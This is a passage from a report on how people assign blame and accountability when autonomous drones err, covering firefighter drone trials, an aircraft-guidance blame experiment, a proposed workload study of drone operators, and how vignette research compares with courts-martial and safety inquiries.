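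People were unsure where the drones belonged in the hierarchy, so they gave confused answers about who was accountable. The drones also introduced new kinds of interaction, which raised further accountability problems. If a drone directs a firefighter to the wrong entrance, for example, the officer in charge cannot ask the drone to justify itself, and has to decide whether the explanation should come from the person who launched it, the person who approved its use or the firefighter who followed it. A fire service could decide who is responsible for explaining a drone's actions before a mission, as it already does for human crew members.

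*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) suggests that the change in roles may add mental work. The drones communicated through sound, lights and a screen. Firefighters found the visual signals adequate but reported information overload from the audio. The researchers expect that drones could move people closer to supervisory decision-making. A crew member could then become accountable for more of the drone's behaviour while finding it harder to take in what the drone reports. These trials reveal confusion about roles, but they don't show how a crew would assign blame after a death.

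### The missing experiment on workload

A literature search found no study that varies an operator's workload and then measures how fair people think it is to blame that operator. In the dairy study, one scenario mentions a busy morning and another describes an operator who is tired after a busy shift. Managers assigned less responsibility in the second scenario, but it also had a smaller loss and a more believable false alert, so the tiredness may not have affected their judgment.

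The nearest experiment is in Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024). Thirty-one people guided simulated aircraft to safety in 40-second missions, with advice from an artificial teammate. Easy missions had four aircraft and hard ones had up to eight. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their blame for the teammate at an average of about 2.7 after easy missions and 3.7 after hard ones.

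The teammate had the same error rate in both conditions, so people seem to have blamed it more when their own job was harder, although more aircraft also gave it more chances to make mistakes. Gall and Stanton conclude that people accepted more of the blame themselves with some kinds of teammate. But their two questions measured only how much people blamed the teammate, and someone who blames a partner less may think that nobody was at fault. No outside observer judged the participants.

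An experiment to fill the gap could use the earlier example of the missed veto, in which a drone attacks a bus. Observers would watch a recording of the operator's screen. One group would see an operator supervising four drones, with time to check every request, and the other would see an operator supervising forty, too many to keep up with. The bus request, the operator's failure to open it and the number of deaths would be the same in both recordings. Half of each group would learn that the operator had asked for that number of drones, and the other half that a commander had ordered it.

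The observers would then rate the operator's causal contribution, responsibility and blame separately, and say whether a reprimand would be fair. They would answer the same questions about the commander. They should also estimate how many requests a competent person could have checked, so that researchers can distinguish observers who overlooked the overload from those who recognised it and blamed the operator anyway, as the participants did with the distracted drivers.

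A study with about 350 observers would have an 80% chance of detecting a workload effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Testing whether the effect depends on who chose the load would need considerably more observers. Having some observers try the forty-drone task before they judge would also show whether experiencing the load makes them more lenient. If the operators in the recordings rated themselves on the same questions, the study could measure how far observers' judgements differ from the operators' own.

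### From vignettes to courts-martial

Most experiments on observers use vignettes, short invented cases in which the researcher changes one detail at a time. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions, so a difference in ratings is good evidence that the detail caused it. Real accidents never allow such a clean comparison. Vignettes can therefore help predict how the public might react to a drone strike, and which facts a military spokesperson or defence lawyer would need to explain.

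Vignette studies are a poor guide to what a court-martial would decide. Participants are given the facts and usually answer alone within minutes, using a scale. A court-martial has to establish the facts from logs, witnesses and experts who may disagree. Its members hear both sides, receive instructions on the law and decide whether the prosecution has proved a particular offence. In US military law, for example, a person who fails at a duty through lack of ability, rather than negligence or unwillingness, is not guilty of dereliction. A court would therefore have to consider whether an operator could have kept up, which most vignettes leave out.

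Safety inquiries have a different purpose, which is to find causes and prevent another accident. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown looked well beyond the crew's decision to fire. Investigators can still have the biases that vignettes reveal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that people often blame an operator's response even when an investigation has found other factors. It attributes this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome focus on what the operator did wrong rather than on what made sense at the time.

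Vignettes share this weakness because they almost always reveal the harm before asking for a judgement. To measure its effect, researchers could stop the recording of the bus just before the attack for some observers and ask them which request the operator should open next. For evidence closer to a real court, they could give mock panels of serving officers the full log and the operator's testimony, and let them deliberate before reaching a verdict.
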